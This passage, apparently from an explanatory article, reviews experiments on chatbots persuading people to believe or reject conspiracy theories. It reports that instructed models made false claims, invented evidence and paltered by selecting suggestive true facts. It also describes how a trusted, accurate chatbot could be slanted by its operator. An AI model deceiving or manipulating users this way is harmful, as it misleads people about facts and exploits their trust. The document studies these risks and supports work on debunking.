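| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

These chatbots persuaded people despite making many false claims. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading ones. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations in which the chatbot hadn't followed its instructions, the ratings slightly favoured the honest chatbot. Neither result suggests that people penalized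 a chatbot heavily for errors they couldn't easily see.

But more false claims didn't always mean more persuasion. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, yet Claude changed people's views more. The models also differ in many other ways, so the instruction to be accurate is a better test of how much false claims add to persuasion.

#### What happened when the chatbot had to be accurate

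In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them barely changed.

Part of the drop came from the chatbot changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85%:

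0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

If the chatbot had never changed sides, its effect would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 7. So slightly over half of the drop came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory.

This is the reverse of the argument that errors limit persuasion. The listeners couldn't reliably detect false claims, and the chatbot had trouble arguing convincingly for a false conclusion without making such claims. In the British political experiments, false claims didn't seem especially persuasive. The difference may be that plenty of true facts support both sides of most policy debates, while far fewer support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

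Costello and colleagues treat the results of this experiment as exploratory. They recruited its participants separately instead of randomly assigning people to the accurate or the standard version, and these participants were about 11 years younger on average. A gap this large is unlikely to come from age alone, but the instruction may have made the chatbot more cautious in tone.

Even when the chatbot was accurate, it raised belief in the conspiracy by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, a technique called paltering. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model, belief rose by 11.5 points.

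An instruction to be accurate protects people only if the chatbot's operator chooses to include it. Safeguards in the model itself are harder to remove. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, but it argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points. The other three new models mostly promoted the conspiracy as instructed, so newer models don't necessarily have this protection.

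### How greater accuracy could change the risk

As chatbots become more accurate, people may trust them more, and a company, government or campaign could exploit that trust by introducing a slant. Jones and colleagues' first experiment provides some direct evidence. People learned the right answer after each of their first four conversations with a chatbot, and in the fifth it sometimes argued for a false one. If the chatbot had been right all four times, it moved people's confidence towards the false answer by about 46 points, compared with about 23 if it had been right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, most of the participants were students, and they were least sure about the last question. Still, the chatbot's good record evidently didn't protect people from being misled, and may have made them easier to mislead.

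Trust was also one of the strongest predictors of who changed their mind about conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues calculated the difference in belief between someone who hears a chatbot argue for a theory and a similar person who hears one argue against it. This gap was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. It was 4.2 points narrower for each additional standard deviation in how often people used AI, which could mean that experience makes people more careful. But the researchers didn't assign people to trust AI or use it often, so other differences between people may explain both results.

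If the most distrustful people stop using chatbots, the remaining users will be easier to persuade. Distrust could therefore reduce chatbots' total persuasive effect by keeping people away, while raising the average effect per conversation.

None of these experiments followed people who had used an accurate chatbot for months before its answers became slanted. Slanted answers can mislead even without errors, through a one-sided choice of true facts.

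There is more evidence for the hopeful possibility that accurate chatbots will correct false beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reduce belief in these theories, which are one of the oldest kinds of conspiracy theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied new conspiracy theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can counter such theories as they emerge, before people become deeply attached to them.

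Facts seem to account for most of a chatbot's persuasive effect. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that could give facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A chatbot with better facts should therefore be at least as good at correcting people, without needing to manipulate them.

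The 2026 conspiracy experiments also found that debunking had larger effects than promotion on two measures. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. In the fourth, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, but rose by less than 9 points after promotion by any of the four models. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

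After a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory to people, a second conversation in which a chatbot rebutted the false claims left them less convinced of the theory than they had been before the first one. But the researchers told everyone that they had probably been misled, and gave the correcting chatbot a full transcript of the first conversation. Outside an experiment, people would first have to realize that they needed a correction.

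*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that talking to an accurate chatbot helped people reject false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. People who depend on a chatbot for corrections would still need another way to notice if it became misleading.
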